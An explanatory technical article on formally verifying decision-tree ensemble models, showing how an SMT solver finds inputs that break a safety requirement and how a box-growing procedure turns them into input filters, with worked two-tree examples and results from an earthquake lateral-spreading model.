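# Finding the Input Regions Where a Learned Model Breaks a Safety Requirement, and Turning Them into Input Filters

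## Violating inputs, verifiers and input filters

A machine-learned model is a program whose numerical settings come from example data instead of from a programmer. A training algorithm adjusts those settings until the model's outputs match the examples reasonably well. The settings usually stay fixed after training, so the model is then a mathematical function that always gives the same output for the same input. People can therefore analyse it with mathematical logic, even when nobody understands why it produces a particular output.

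Those tools can be used to find the inputs on which a model breaks a safety rule, and then to keep such inputs away from it. Sato, Kuruma and colleagues at the Japanese company Hitachi developed a way to do this in *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model* (2019), and published a journal version, *Formal Verification of a Decision-Tree Ensemble Model* (2020). In their method, a verifier finds one input that breaks the rule, a search expands that input into a range of values, and a filter blocks every input in that range before it reaches the model.

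### Requirements and domains

A requirement, written φ, is a condition that a model's input and output must satisfy together. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, studies a model that predicts lateral spreading, the sideways slide of the ground towards a riverbank or other open edge during an earthquake. The model uses four inputs: groundwater depth, distance to the open edge, slope, and strength of shaking. Its data come from 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. One requirement is that the model must not predict spreading where the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres, because soil that liquefies at such depths rarely shows effects at the surface. Other requirements concern the output alone, for example that a predicted house price must stay above some minimum.

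A requirement also needs a domain X, the bounded set of inputs over which it must hold. Sato and colleagues bound X by the smallest and largest value of each input variable in the training data. Kumar rounds the observed ranges, which leaves out two of the 7,291 sites. The choice of bounds matters because any guarantee applies only to inputs in X.

A violating input is an input in X on which the model breaks the requirement, and the violating set is the set of all such inputs. The trained model completely determines this set, but nobody has written it down. It results from thousands of parameters that an algorithm chose for other purposes.

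### Testing and formal verification

Testing checks the model on a finite number of inputs, while formal verification can cover every input in X by treating the model as a formula. The requirement fails somewhere in X exactly when there is an input x in X for which the model computes an output y that makes φ false. This search usually uses an SMT solver, which decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic has a solution and returns one if it does. Here, a solution gives a counterexample, which is a specific input that violates the requirement. If there is no solution, the requirement holds on all of X.

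Kumar compared the two approaches on another requirement, that the model not predict spreading at sites more than 2.5 km from an open edge when the shaking is weak. A grid search with 200 values per variable, 1.6 billion inputs in all, took 184 seconds and found no violation. The solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The violating inputs have distances between 2.500 and 2.505 km, a range 5 metres wide, and the grid missed them because its distance values are about 16 metres apart. A finer grid might have found them, but it could still have missed violations in narrower ranges.

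Such a proof is only about the model, and doesn't show that the model predicts real earthquakes well. It also depends on a faithful translation of the model. Kumar had to match the 32-bit precision of the real program and add a constant that XGBoost, the software that built the model, stores separately. Kumar then checked every counterexample against the actual model. A solver can also run out of time. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) note in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* that verification is NP-complete for the models discussed next, so no known method is fast in every case.

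### Decision trees and tree ensembles

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input and outputs a number. Each internal node holds a test, such as "a ≤ 4", and the result decides which branch to follow. The leaf at the end of the path holds the output value. A single tree is rather crude, so a tree ensemble combines many. A random forest averages the values of its trees. XGBoost builds gradient-boosted trees one after another, so that each new tree improves on the sum of the earlier trees' values, and the ensemble outputs the total.

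In the ensembles treated here, every test compares one variable with one number, so the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, with a lower and an upper limit on each input variable. If the boxes of several leaves, one from each tree, overlap, the overlap is also a box, called a cell. Devos and colleagues point out that all inputs in a cell reach the same leaves, so the ensemble gives them the same output. The cells together cover the input space, and the output jumps at most borders between them.

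These jumps can put failures in unexpected places. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained an XGBoost model to estimate whether a breast lump is malignant. They found that, with the other inputs held at certain values, increasing a measure of deformity in the sampled tissue makes the predicted risk drop sharply and then jump back up within a tiny range. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

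Tree ensembles are an old technique but remain competitive on tabular data. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees, neural networks and a foundation model (a large network pre-trained on millions of artificial tables) on 3,030 datasets and found no overall winner. Trees are also faster. In the *Pocket Foundation Models* benchmark (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026), the best foundation model averaged 0.908 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the best boosted trees averaged 0.876. But the foundation model took 151 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while the trees took 1.2 milliseconds on a single ordinary processor core. The foundation model is therefore too slow for a fraud check that has to finish within 2 milliseconds.

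### A model with two inputs and two trees

An ensemble of two trees with two inputs is enough to show the geometry. The inputs, a and b, each range from 0 to 10, so the domain X is a square of area 100. The first tree tests only a, and its value is 0 on [0, 2], 2 on (2, 4], 1 on (4, 8] and 0 on (8, 10]. The second tree tests only b, and its value is 0 on [0, 2], 1 on (2, 6], 2 on (6, 8] and 0 on (8, 10]. The output y is the sum of the two values, and the requirement φ is y < 3.

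Each tree has four leaves, which makes sixteen cells. The table gives the output on each, with the violating ones in bold.

| | a ≤ 2 | 2 < a ≤ 4 | 4 < a ≤ 8 | a > 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **b > 8** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **6 < b ≤ 8** | 2 | **4** | **3** | 2 |
| **2 < b ≤ 6** | 1 | **3** | 2 | 1 |
| **b ≤ 2** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Here (2,4] means the values above 2 up to and including 4. Two of the three violating cells form a column, (2,4]×(2,8], where the first range is for a and the second for b. Its area is 2 × 6 = 12. The third cell, (4,8]×(6,8], extends right from the top of the column and adds 4 × 2 = 8. The violating set is an upside-down L with an area of 20 out of 100. Neither tree outputs more than 2, so neither breaks the requirement alone, and checking the trees one at a time would miss the violations.

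### Retraining or filtering

Suppose the verifier returns the counterexample a = 3, b = 5, where the output is 3. In ordinary software, a programmer would find and correct the faulty line. A learned model has no such line, but developers can retrain it with the counterexample and similar cases added to the data. Sato and colleagues object that retraining may affect the entire model and introduce new failures elsewhere, which software engineers call regression, and that developers have little control over whether this happens.

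Decent evidence supports this worry, though much of it comes from a different kind of model. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 repair methods on neural networks that classify images. Editable Training corrected 36.49% of the model's mistakes but introduced new ones on 12.39% of all test inputs. The trade is worse than these percentages suggest, because there are normally far more test inputs than mistakes. Gentler methods introduced fewer new mistakes but also corrected fewer. GenMuNN, for example, caused almost no regression but fixed nothing on four of the five datasets. Repairs corrected more than 5% of the faults without reducing overall accuracy in only 11 of 63 cases.

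For trees, the earthquake model is a more direct test. The original XGBoost version broke all four of Kumar's requirements. Kumar retrained it under monotone constraints, which force the output to move in only one direction as a chosen input rises. The retrained version met one of the four requirements, and its accuracy fell from 82.5% to 69.3%. A related tree-based model with constraints on all four inputs met three, with an accuracy of 67.2%. None of the 33 variants met all four requirements with an accuracy above 80%.

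An input filter is a small program that compares each incoming input with a stored list of ranges and sends any input inside them to a fallback, which may be simpler software, a default answer or a person. (Developers can also check the output after the model has run.) The filter doesn't change the model or how the system behaves outside the listed ranges, so it can't cause the regressions that retraining can, provided that the fallback itself meets the requirement. However, the flaw stays in the model, and the fallback has to handle every input the filter stops. Retraining seems the cleaner solution when it works and a second verification confirms it. The main reason to use a filter is that some failures survive retraining, and judging by Kumar's results, there may be many of them.

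### Why one counterexample is too little

A filter needs ranges, but the verifier returns a single point. If the filter blocks only (3, 5), the input (3.001, 5) still passes through and produces the same forbidden output, as does every other point in its cell. Repeatedly running the verifier and excluding each point it finds would never finish with real-valued inputs. With 32-bit inputs, the number of points is finite, but the cell (2,4]×(2,6] alone holds about 10¹⁴ of them, and listing them at a thousand solver calls per second would take more than three thousand years. Sato and colleagues dismiss the point-by-point approach as impractical for this reason. It remains feasible when the inputs are categories with few enough combinations to list.

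A single counterexample is also a poor guide to how far a violation extends. For the groundwater rule, one counterexample that Kumar lists is a site barely past the limit, at 5.001 metres, where the model put the probability of spreading at 52%. The same model gives 91% for another site, with groundwater at 5.65 metres, so the violation is not just a small error near the limit, as the first site alone might suggest.

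Finding the region where a model violates a requirement is a separate task from finding a counterexample. Sato and colleagues expand a box outwards from the first violating input. Matsunaga and Yoshimura (2024), in *Formal Verification and Summarization of Results for Tree Ensemble Models*, instead enumerate all the violations and then summarise the regions where they lie, so that developers can deal with them.

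### Leaks and needless blocks

A filter can go wrong in two ways. A leak is a violating input that the filter lets through, and a needless block is a harmless input that it stops. If V is the violating set and B is the region that the filter blocks, the leaks are the part of V outside B, and the needless blocks are the part of B outside V. Two ratios measure how well the region fits:

- coverage = volume of (V ∩ B) / volume of V
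- purity = volume of (V ∩ B) / volume of B

Here V ∩ B is the part that the two regions share. Full coverage means that the leaks have no volume, and full purity means the same for the needless blocks. (With two inputs, volume is just area.)

The smallest single box that contains all of the upside-down L is (2,8]×(2,8], with an area of 36. Nothing leaks, so coverage is 100%, but the box also includes the notch of the L, (4,8]×(2,6], which is 16 units of harmless inputs. Its purity is therefore 20/36, or about 56%. A region like this, which contains the whole set sought and may contain more, is an outer approximation. The column (2,4]×(2,8] is an inner approximation because it lies entirely inside the violating set. Its purity is 100%, but it covers only 12 of the 20 units and leaks the other 8.

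Between these two boxes there is a sliding scale. Let the right-hand edge of the box stand at a = t, with t anywhere from 4 to 8. Then

- area of leaks = 2(8 − t)
- area of needless blocks = 4(t − 4)

Moving the edge one unit to the right removes 2 units of leaks but adds 4 units of needless blocks, and no position eliminates both.

A filter with two boxes, one for the column and one for the arm, matches the violating set exactly, so the conflict comes from the coarseness of the ranges. But an exact filter can require too many boxes. Sato and colleagues point out that a hundred trees with two paths each give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of paths, about 10³⁰. Many of those combinations may be empty, but the rest can still be far too many to list, and then the filter has to use larger boxes and accept either some leaks or some blocked harmless inputs. Their own method gives priority to preventing leaks.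 It first builds boxes meant to contain every violating input, then trims away harmless ones.

The harm from needless blocking depends on which inputs arrive in practice, and the area of the blocked region doesn't measure that. The box (2,8]×(2,8] covers 36% of the domain. But if most real inputs fall in the notch of the L, a filter built on that box will send all of them to the fallback, even though the model handles them correctly.

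## From one counterexample to a box

Sato and colleagues grow a box by checking one thin strip of inputs after another for violations. Each check has to account for every input in the strip, which testing can't do, so they use a verifier for every check. A single box can take hundreds of checks, so the verifier's speed largely determines which models the method can handle.

### Writing the model as a formula

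Sato and colleagues turn every path from the root of a tree to a leaf into an implication: if the input satisfies all the conditions on the path, the tree's value is the number at the leaf. Suppose that the first tree of the worked example tests a ≤ 4 at its root, then a ≤ 2 on one branch and a ≤ 8 on the other. With y₁ for the value of this tree, its four paths become

- (a ≤ 4) ∧ (a ≤ 2) → y₁ = 0
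- (a ≤ 4) ∧ ¬(a ≤ 2) → y₁ = 2
- ¬(a ≤ 4) ∧ (a ≤ 8) → y₁ = 1
- ¬(a ≤ 4) ∧ ¬(a ≤ 8) → y₁ = 0

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if the left side holds, so does the right". Any input meets the conditions of exactly one path. The other three implications are true because their left sides are false, so all four can be joined with "and". The second tree adds four implications for its value y₂, and the equation y = y₁ + y₂ completes the description of the model, F_M. For a random forest, the last equation would average y₁ and y₂ instead of adding them.

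The solver receives the formula

F = F_M ∧ ¬φ ∧ ρ

where ρ restricts the input to some region, at first the whole domain X. In the example, ¬φ is y ≥ 3, and ρ is 0 ≤ a ≤ 10 together with 0 ≤ b ≤ 10. One solution is a = 3, b = 3, y₁ = 2, y₂ = 1, y = 3, and its first two numbers are a counterexample.

Because F contains the negated requirement, an answer of "unsatisfiable" proves that no input in the region violates the requirement. (The 2019 text has "satisfies" here, where it must mean "violates".) Kumar points out that the decision procedure for formulas like this, which contain only linear arithmetic on real numbers, always terminates with one of the two answers. It may still take too long to be practical.

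The solver reaches its answer by ruling out whole groups of inputs. If a > 8, for example, then y₁ = 0, so y₂ would have to be at least 3. No leaf of the second tree has a value above 2, so the solver rules out the right-hand column of the domain in one step, whatever the value of b.

The important part of F for growing a box is ρ. Replacing ρ with the limits of a smaller region restricts the question to that region and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

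### Formula length and solving time

A tree in which every path has d tests has 2ᵈ leaves, so T such trees produce T × 2ᵈ implications with d conditions each. The length of the formula therefore grows linearly with the number of trees and exponentially with their depth. For example, a hundred trees give 800 implications at depth 3 and 102,400 at depth 10. Sato and colleagues note that the length doesn't depend on the number of input variables. Trained trees often have fewer leaves than their depth allows. Kumar's model, with 100 trees of depth 5, has 2,380 leaves out of a possible 3,200, and a check on it typically takes less than 5 seconds.

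A short formula can still be hard to solve, because the solver may have to check combinations of leaves from different trees. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) tried to list every cell of ensembles that recognise handwritten digits, with trees of depth 10. This worked for up to four trees, but with five it was still running when the experimenters stopped it after 72 hours. An SMT solver can discard many combinations at once instead of listing every cell, but it isn't guaranteed to find such shortcuts.

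*Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that checking a tree ensemble for sensitivity is NP-hard even if every tree makes a single test. A model is sensitive if changing only certain chosen inputs can change its decision. The proof uses the subset-sum problem: given a list of whole numbers, do some of them add up to exactly k? For each number, one tree contributes either that number or nothing, depending on a yes-or-no input. One last tree contributes −k − 0.5 or −k + 0.5, depending on its own input. Switching that input changes the sign of the total only if the other trees add up to exactly k. A fast check for sensitivity would therefore also solve the subset-sum problem quickly, which no known method always does. The difficulty also depends on the requirement. An upper limit on the output of one-test trees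 is much easier to check, since each variable can be set separately to the value that gives the highest total.

Kumar's earthquake model shows that a simpler check can prove a requirement much faster. One requirement was that stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk. This compares two inputs, so the direct formula contains the model twice, and proving it for the retrained version took 480 seconds. But if no tree's value ever falls as shaking increases, the sum of the trees can't fall either. Checking all 100 trees separately took 0.6 seconds and proved the same thing. A failed check doesn't show that the model breaks the requirement, because the sum can rise steadily even when some trees' values fall. Checking trees separately also doesn't help with a limit on the output, such as y < 3 in the worked example, where no single tree breaks the limit.

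### Faster verifiers for trees

Several tools exploit the structure of trees. VoTE, described in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani), first computes rough limits on the output over a large box and splits the box only if those limits don't settle whether the requirement holds. On the whole domain of the worked example, each tree's value lies between 0 and 2, so the output lies between 0 and 4, which is inconclusive. VoTE would then split the domain along the leaves of the first tree. In the columns a ≤ 2 and a > 8, the output can't exceed 2, which proves the requirement there for every value of b. Only the two middle columns need another split.

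This saves a lot of time on some models. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani checked whether small changes to an input could alter the predicted class. For a random forest of 25 trees with depth 15 that predicts vehicle collisions, the older version of VoTE, which lists all cells, took 1,637 seconds, and the newer version took 2 seconds. The speed-up was smaller for boosted trees on handwritten digits, between 1.4 and 4.9 times, and VoTE gave no result for 75 trees of depth 10 when every pixel could vary. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) reports a nearly linear speed-up on parallel hardware and attributes it to VoTE's low memory use.

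Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, take a related approach with their tool silva. Abstract interpretation is a program analysis technique that runs a program on a simple description of a whole set of inputs, instead of on one input at a time. Boxes suit decision trees particularly well as descriptions because a test such as a ≤ 4 splits a box into two boxes that together contain exactly the original inputs, so no precision is lost. A test on a + b would split it into pieces that are not boxes. When silva finds a failure, it returns a whole set of failing inputs, which would be a better starting point for growth than the single point Sato and colleagues use.

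Veritas, a tool by Devos and colleagues, searches for the ensemble's largest output. It picks one leaf per tree, repeatedly extending the highest-scoring partial choice. The score is the sum of the leaf values picked so far, plus the highest value available from each remaining tree among leaves that overlap with the choice. No completion of a partial choice can exceed its score, so the highest current score is an upper bound on the output. Veritas also gives less weight to the estimated part of the score so that it finds complete choices early, and these provide real inputs and lower bounds on the maximum. The search can stop before it finds the maximum if the upper bound falls below 3, which proves the requirement y < 3, or if the lower bound reaches 3, which gives a counterexample.

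More recent work has focused on the translation into a formula. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) replaces the real-valued inputs with yes-or-no variables, one for each threshold in the trees. Other yes-or-no variables record which nodes the input visits, so arithmetic is needed only for the final sum. A conventional SMT translation exceeded the one-hour limit on eight of 13 ensembles. On those eight, the new translation's average time ranged from 5.6 seconds to about 20 minutes, although some individual checks on the hardest model also timed out. Both translations ran on the same solver, Z3, so the difference comes from the formula.

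Ahmad and colleagues also compared their method with Veritas, which found no solution within the hour on the three largest ensembles trained on real data. The comparison is slightly unfair because Veritas had to maximise the difference between two outputs, while their method only had to decide whether the difference could pass a fixed limit. As *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) points out, checking against a fixed limit is potentially much easier than searching for the optimum. The strip checks in box growth also use a fixed limit.

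By 2026, Varshney and colleagues had raised the scale to 800 trees of depth 8 by combining an SMT solver with mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation method in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents XCount, a tool that estimates how many of a model's cells are sensitive, within a chosen margin of error and confidence level, instead of searching for one example. On 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, XCount was about ten times faster than general counting tools. Its count shows how widespread a problem is, but building a filter also requires the locations of the sensitive cells.

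The sensitivity figures suggest that a plain SMT translation is now far from the fastest option, though they don't carry over directly to requirements on a single input. A faster tool could replace the solver that Sato and colleagues use, because after the first counterexample their growth procedure needs only a yes or no for each strip. They say that the same procedure would work for neural networks with a suitable verifier. *Formal Verification of AI Model Bahaviors Trained by XGBoost Machine-learning Method* (Kuruma, Myojin and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the same Hitachi group, tries to reduce computation in another way. It reduces the model before verifying it, which gives some control over the balance between computation and precision.

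A replacement verifier may err in one direction but not the other. If it wrongly reports a violation in a strip, the box includes some harmless inputs, but if it misses a violation, the box may stop growing too early. Ahmad and colleagues round leaf values in the direction that avoids missed violations, so a report of no violation is a proof, while a reported violation may be an input that only comes close to violating the requirement.

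### Growing the box strip by strip

The growth procedure starts with a counterexample and a fixed step for each variable. It works as follows:

1. Set both the lower and the upper limit of every variable to its value in the counterexample. The box is now a single point.
2. Take one variable and one direction, for example a upwards. Form the strip next to that side of the box. In a, it runs from the current upper limit to one step beyond. In every other variable, it is exactly as wide as the box.
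3. Cut off any part of the strip that lies outside the domain X.
4. Run the verifier with ρ limited to the strip.
5. If the strip contains a violating input, extend the box to the far edge of the strip. If an earlier strip in this direction is on record as a tentative no-violation range, make that range final and clear the record.
6. If the strip contains no violating input, record it as the tentative no-violation range for this direction, replacing any earlier one.
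7. Continue with the opposite direction and then with the other variables. When all of them have had their turn, one pass is complete. If any side of the box moved, begin another pass. Otherwise, stop.

A direction that is closed in one pass can open in a later one. The strip above a covers only the box's current range in b, so when the box grows in b, the next strip above a is larger and may contain a violation that the previous one missed. The procedure therefore keeps trying all directions until a whole pass leaves the box unchanged.

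Replacing a tentative range loses nothing because, as long as a side hasn't moved, each new strip next to it contains the previous one. When the side moves, the box expands to include the whole strip, even the part the verifier had already proved harmless. The final no-violation ranges therefore lie inside the box, and they later help narrow it. Tentative ranges that never become final stay outside the box.

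The procedure always ends because the domain is bounded. If each step is 1/r of the domain's width in that variable, the box's two sides in each variable can make at most r + 1 moves in total. Every pass except the last makes at least one move, so s variables need at most s(r + 1) + 1 passes, each with 2s calls to the verifier. With seven variables and r = 100, the limit is 708 passes and 9,912 calls. The actual numbers are usually much lower because several sides can move in the same pass.

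### The example from (3, 3)

Suppose the solver returns the counterexample a = 3, b = 3, and the step is 1 for both variables. For each pass, the table shows whether the strip in each direction contained a violating input.

| Pass | a up | a down | b up | b down | Box after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | [2,4]×[2,4] |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no | [2,4]×[2,5] |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no | [2,4]×[2,6] |
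| 4 | no | no | yes | no | [2,4]×[2,7] |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | no | [2,5]×[2,8] |
| 6 | yes | no | no | no | [2,6]×[2,8] |
| 7 | yes | no | no | no | [2,7]×[2,8] |
| 8 | yes | no | no | no | [2,8]×[2,8] |
| 9 | no | no | no | no | [2,8]×[2,8] |

In the first pass, the box has no height yet, so the strip in the direction of increasing a is a line segment, with a in (3,4] and b = 3. The strips in all four directions contain violations, so the box grows into a square.

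In passes 2 to 4, the box grows up the column of the upside-down L. The strip to its right lies in the harmless notch, where the output is at most 2. The procedure records this strip as (4,5]×[2,4], then replaces it with (4,5]×[2,5] and then (4,5]×[2,6].

Pass 5 is the turning point because the box now reaches up to b = 7. The strip on the right is therefore (4,5]×[2,7], and its top unit belongs to the arm of the L, where the output is 1 + 2 = 3. The box absorbs all 5 units of the strip, although only 1 unit is violating, and the range (4,5]×[2,6] becomes final. In each of passes 6 to 8, the box similarly absorbs a strip of area 6, of which only 2 units are violating.

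Pass 9 finds no violation on any side, so growth ends after 36 solver calls, 12 of which found a violation. The final box is [2,8]×[2,8], with an area of 36. Apart from the harmless edges at a = 2 and b = 2, it is the smallest box around the whole L. The procedure has recorded only 4 of the notch's 16 units, the range (4,5]×[2,6], because the right-hand side moved in each of passes 5 to 8 and no new tentative range could form there.

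The last pass proves that the four strips around the box contain no violations, but it doesn't check inputs farther away, such as a = 9.5. Sato and colleagues therefore run the verifier again on everything outside the box and grow another box if it finds a violation.

### Choosing the step

Sato and colleagues set the step with a parameter r_a. If a variable ranges from min to max in the domain, its step is

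(max − min) / r_a

rounded up to a whole number for variables that take only whole values. A larger r_a therefore means thinner strips. The example has r_a = 10. In their own experiments, they mostly use r_a = 100, so that each strip is 1% of the domain's width.

With r_a = 2 in the example, the step is 5. The first pass expands the box to [0,8]×[0,8], and the second doesn't expand it further. This takes 8 calls instead of 36, but the area is 64 and the purity falls from 56% to 31%. With r_a = 20, growth takes 16 passes and 64 calls and ends with the same box as r_a = 10. Thinner strips can't improve the result here because the box already fits as tightly as a single box can. They also make the recorded no-violation range thinner, (4,4.5]×[2,6], which leaves a smaller known violation-free region to use when narrowing the box.

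When the violating region is narrow, the step size matters much more. In Kumar's earthquake model, for example, the violating distances form a band 5 metres wide. Distances in the domain run from 0 to 3.29 km, so r_a = 100 would give a step of about 33 metres. A box extending one step in each direction from the counterexample at 2.501 km would be about 66 metres wide, thirteen times the width of the band. A step of 1 metre would fit far better, but it would need an r_a of 3,290. The procedure does not require every variable to have the same r_a, so a separate value for distance would seem the obvious remedy.

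If a harmless gap separates two violating areas, the step also affects whether one box covers both. Thin strips can stop inside the gap and leave the second area for another box. A strip wider than the gap reaches across it, so the box includes both areas and everything between them. Sato and colleagues suggest starting with coarse settings to see whether the computation finishes in an acceptable time, then refining them gradually.

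### Meshes, boxes and hypercubes

Sato and colleagues compare moving one side at a time with two other ways to grow a range. In the mesh strategy, a grid divides the input space into small blocks, and the range grows by one neighbouring block at a time, each with its own solver call. The range can take any shape the grid allows. In the hypercube strategy, all variables expand at once, and a single solver call covers the whole surrounding layer.

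Suppose the current range is a cube in s variables, with edges α blocks long. It has 2s faces, and each face touches α^(s−1) neighbouring blocks. Extending it by one layer therefore takes 2s·α^(s−1) calls with a mesh, 2s calls with a box, and one call with a hypercube. The table also shows what each strategy would do in the worked example, starting from (3, 3) with step 1. Those results hold if the mesh lines fall on whole numbers, no block is checked twice, and the hypercube expands by one unit on all four sides until it meets the edge of the domain.

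| Strategy | Calls per round | Total calls in the example | Final area | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | 2s·α^(s−1) | 42 | 20 | 100% |
| Box | 2s | 36 | 36 | 56% |
| Hypercube | 1 | 6 | 64 | 31% |

The mesh reproduces the L exactly with only six more calls than the box needs, partly because the mesh lines happen to coincide with the thresholds of the trees. But this small difference grows quickly with the number of variables. With seven variables and a range ten blocks wide, one round takes 2 × 7 × 10⁶ calls, or 14 million, compared with 14 for the box. At a thousand calls per second, that round would take almost four hours.

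The hypercube has the opposite weakness and includes too many harmless inputs. In the example, the violating set extends up and to the right of the starting point, but the cube also extends down and to the left, to the edge of the domain. A filter built on it would block 44 units of harmless inputs to catch 20 units of violating ones.

Sato and colleagues chose the box as a compromise between these two drawbacks. That seems right for models with many variables, because the number of mesh calls grows so quickly. For two or three variables, a mesh would often be practical and would avoid much of the narrowing that a box needs afterwards.

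## Whether the boxes contain every violating input

Growth checks only the strips next to a box, so it can miss a second group of violating inputs beyond a harmless gap just one step wide.

A small change to the worked example creates such a gap. Suppose that the first tree's value stays 0 on (8,9] but rises to 2 on (9,10]. The output on (9,10]×(2,8] is then 3 or 4, which adds 6 units to the violating set and brings it to 26. Growth from (3,3) with a step of 1 proceeds as before and ends with [2,8]×[2,8]. The last strip tried on the right is (8,9]×[2,8], where the output never exceeds 2, so the box does not expand into it. A filter built on this box alone covers 20/26, or 77%, of the violating set, and the missing 23% cannot be detected from the growth procedure's result.

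### The outer loop

Sato and colleagues run the growth procedure inside a loop that keeps searching the rest of the domain:

1. Start with an empty list of ranges. Let ρ be the condition that the input lies in X.
2. Run the verifier on F_M ∧ ¬φ ∧ ρ.
3. If it returns a counterexample, grow a box around it. Narrow the box, and add the pieces that remain to the list.
4. Add to ρ the condition that the input lies outside the box as it was before narrowing. Go back to step 2.
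5. If the verifier answers "unsatisfiable", stop and return the list.

For the first box of the example, the condition in step 4 is a < 2 ∨ a > 8 ∨ b < 2 ∨ b > 8, where ∨ means "or". With s variables, each box adds one condition with 2s alternatives.

In the changed example, the second run of step 2 might return (9.5, 5). Growing a box from that point takes four passes and ends with [8.5,10]×[2,8]. In the third pass, the strip on the left is [7.5,8.5)×[3,7], which contains violating inputs because it overlaps the arm of the L. But ρ already excludes the first box, so the verifier reports no violation, and the second box doesn't grow back across the gap. The third run of step 2 returns "unsatisfiable". The whole search takes 55 solver calls. The two boxes have a combined area of 45 and contain the whole violating set, which has an area of 26.

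### Proof of coverage

Sato and colleagues argue informally that every violating input ends up in one of the ranges. A proof has to account for any pieces of a box that narrowing has thrown away, because step 4 excludes the whole box and no later call searches those pieces again.

Narrowing cuts a box into pieces. It always keeps the piece that contains the starting counterexample and drops any other piece only if the verifier finds no violating input there under the current ρ. Suppose the loop has ended, and let v be any violating input in X.

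- The final "unsatisfiable" means that X contains no violating input outside the boxes, so v lies in at least one of them. Let B be the earliest box that contains v.
- During the narrowing of B, ρ excluded only the boxes before B. None of those contains v, so v satisfied ρ.
- One of the pieces of B contains v. If it is the piece with the starting counterexample, the method kept it. If it is another piece, v was a solution to the verifier's formula for that piece, so the answer can't have been "unsatisfiable", and the method kept it too.

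Either way, v lies in a range on the list, and coverage is 100%.

It matters that B is the earliest such box, because a piece dropped from a later box may well contain violating inputs if they also lie in an earlier box and ρ keeps the verifier from finding them. Dropping the piece does no harm, since the ranges from the earlier box already contain those inputs.

The proof also assumes that the pieces leave no gaps between them. If a cut at a = 4 leaves a < 4 on one side and a > 4 on the other, inputs with a exactly 4 belong to neither piece, so the boxes can miss them. Sato and colleagues mention that a program has to record which limits belong to a range, but they omit the details. Mistakes here would matter most for whole-number inputs, such as the number of bedrooms, because many real inputs lie exactly on a limit.

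### Whether the loop ends

Each box stops growing, but Sato and colleagues give no limit on the number of boxes, and for some requirements there is no limit. For example, with the original two trees and the requirement "if a = b, then y < 3", the violating inputs are the two pieces of the diagonal where a = b lies in (2, 4] or (6, 8]. The strip to the right of the counterexample (3, 3) has b = 3 and a > 3, so it contains no input with a = b, and neither do the other three strips. The box therefore remains a single point, and with real-valued inputs the loop would collect points on the diagonal forever.

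If the requirement concerns the output alone, the loop always ends for a tree ensemble. Sato and colleagues don't give an argument for this, but there is a short one. The output is constant on a cell, so if one input in a cell violates the requirement, they all do. Suppose the first box contains an input from such a cell, and the cell extends past the box's upper bound in one variable. Increasing that variable from that input, with the others fixed, leads out of the box and into the next strip without leaving the cell. The strip therefore contains a violating input, and the box has to grow. The same holds on every side, so the box can't stop growing before it contains the whole cell.

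The first box therefore contains every violating cell it touches. The second box starts in an untouched cell, so ρ excludes no part of that cell, and the same reasoning applies. No two boxes can start in the same cell, so there are at most as many boxes as violating cells. The argument also works for Kumar's groundwater rule. Its input condition limits a single variable, so the violating part of each cell is still a box.

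The number of cells is finite but can be enormous. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* gives a limit of 2^(dT) combinations of paths for T trees of depth d, so a hundred trees of depth 3 can have up to about 10⁹⁰. Counting thresholds gives a much lower limit. These trees contain at most 700 thresholds, which can divide a domain with seven variables into at most 101⁷ blocks, or about 10¹⁴, and there can't be more cells than blocks.

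A box usually covers many cells, so the actual number should be far smaller. On a house-price model with 100 trees, Sato and colleagues' loop ended after one box for one requirement and two for another.

### Inputs outside the domain

A decision tree returns an output for any numeric input, even one far outside X. In the changed example, a = 12 reaches the same leaf as a = 9.5, so the input (12, 5) produces the forbidden output 3, but no box contains it because none extends beyond a = 10. Inputs outside the domain can be ordinary. For example, one of the two sites that Kumar's domain leaves out has a slope of 10.9%, just above the 10.5% limit.

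A missing value also puts an input outside the domain. According to XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the trees learn during training which branch to take when a value is missing, so the model still returns an output. A filter that compares the missing value with a box's limits will typically treat the input as outside the box and let it through. Zeros can cause the same problem, because some data formats leave them out and XGBoost's trees then treat them as missing. The filter may therefore check a zero while the model follows the branch for a missing value.

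### Unfinished runs, incomplete requirements and retraining

The proof holds only if the solver's final result is "unsatisfiable". Sato and colleagues stopped any run after 24 hours, and they acknowledge that the ranges from an interrupted run don't include all violating inputs. They suggest that these ranges can still show developers roughly where the failures are and supply data for retraining. Random sampling can estimate how much of the violating set is still uncovered, but an estimate is a weaker guarantee than a proof. A solver can also time out on a single call and return "unknown", and the proof is invalid if the program treats that result as "no counterexample".

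Even a complete list of ranges covers only violations of the requirement as written. Kumar describes the four earthquake requirements as necessary but not sufficient, so a model could meet all of them and still have learned something physically wrong. For example, Kumar cautiously set the limit in the groundwater rule at 5 metres, although earlier research had found negligible surface effects with groundwater deeper than 3 to 4 metres. A filter built on this rule would not catch a false prediction of spreading at 4.5 metres.

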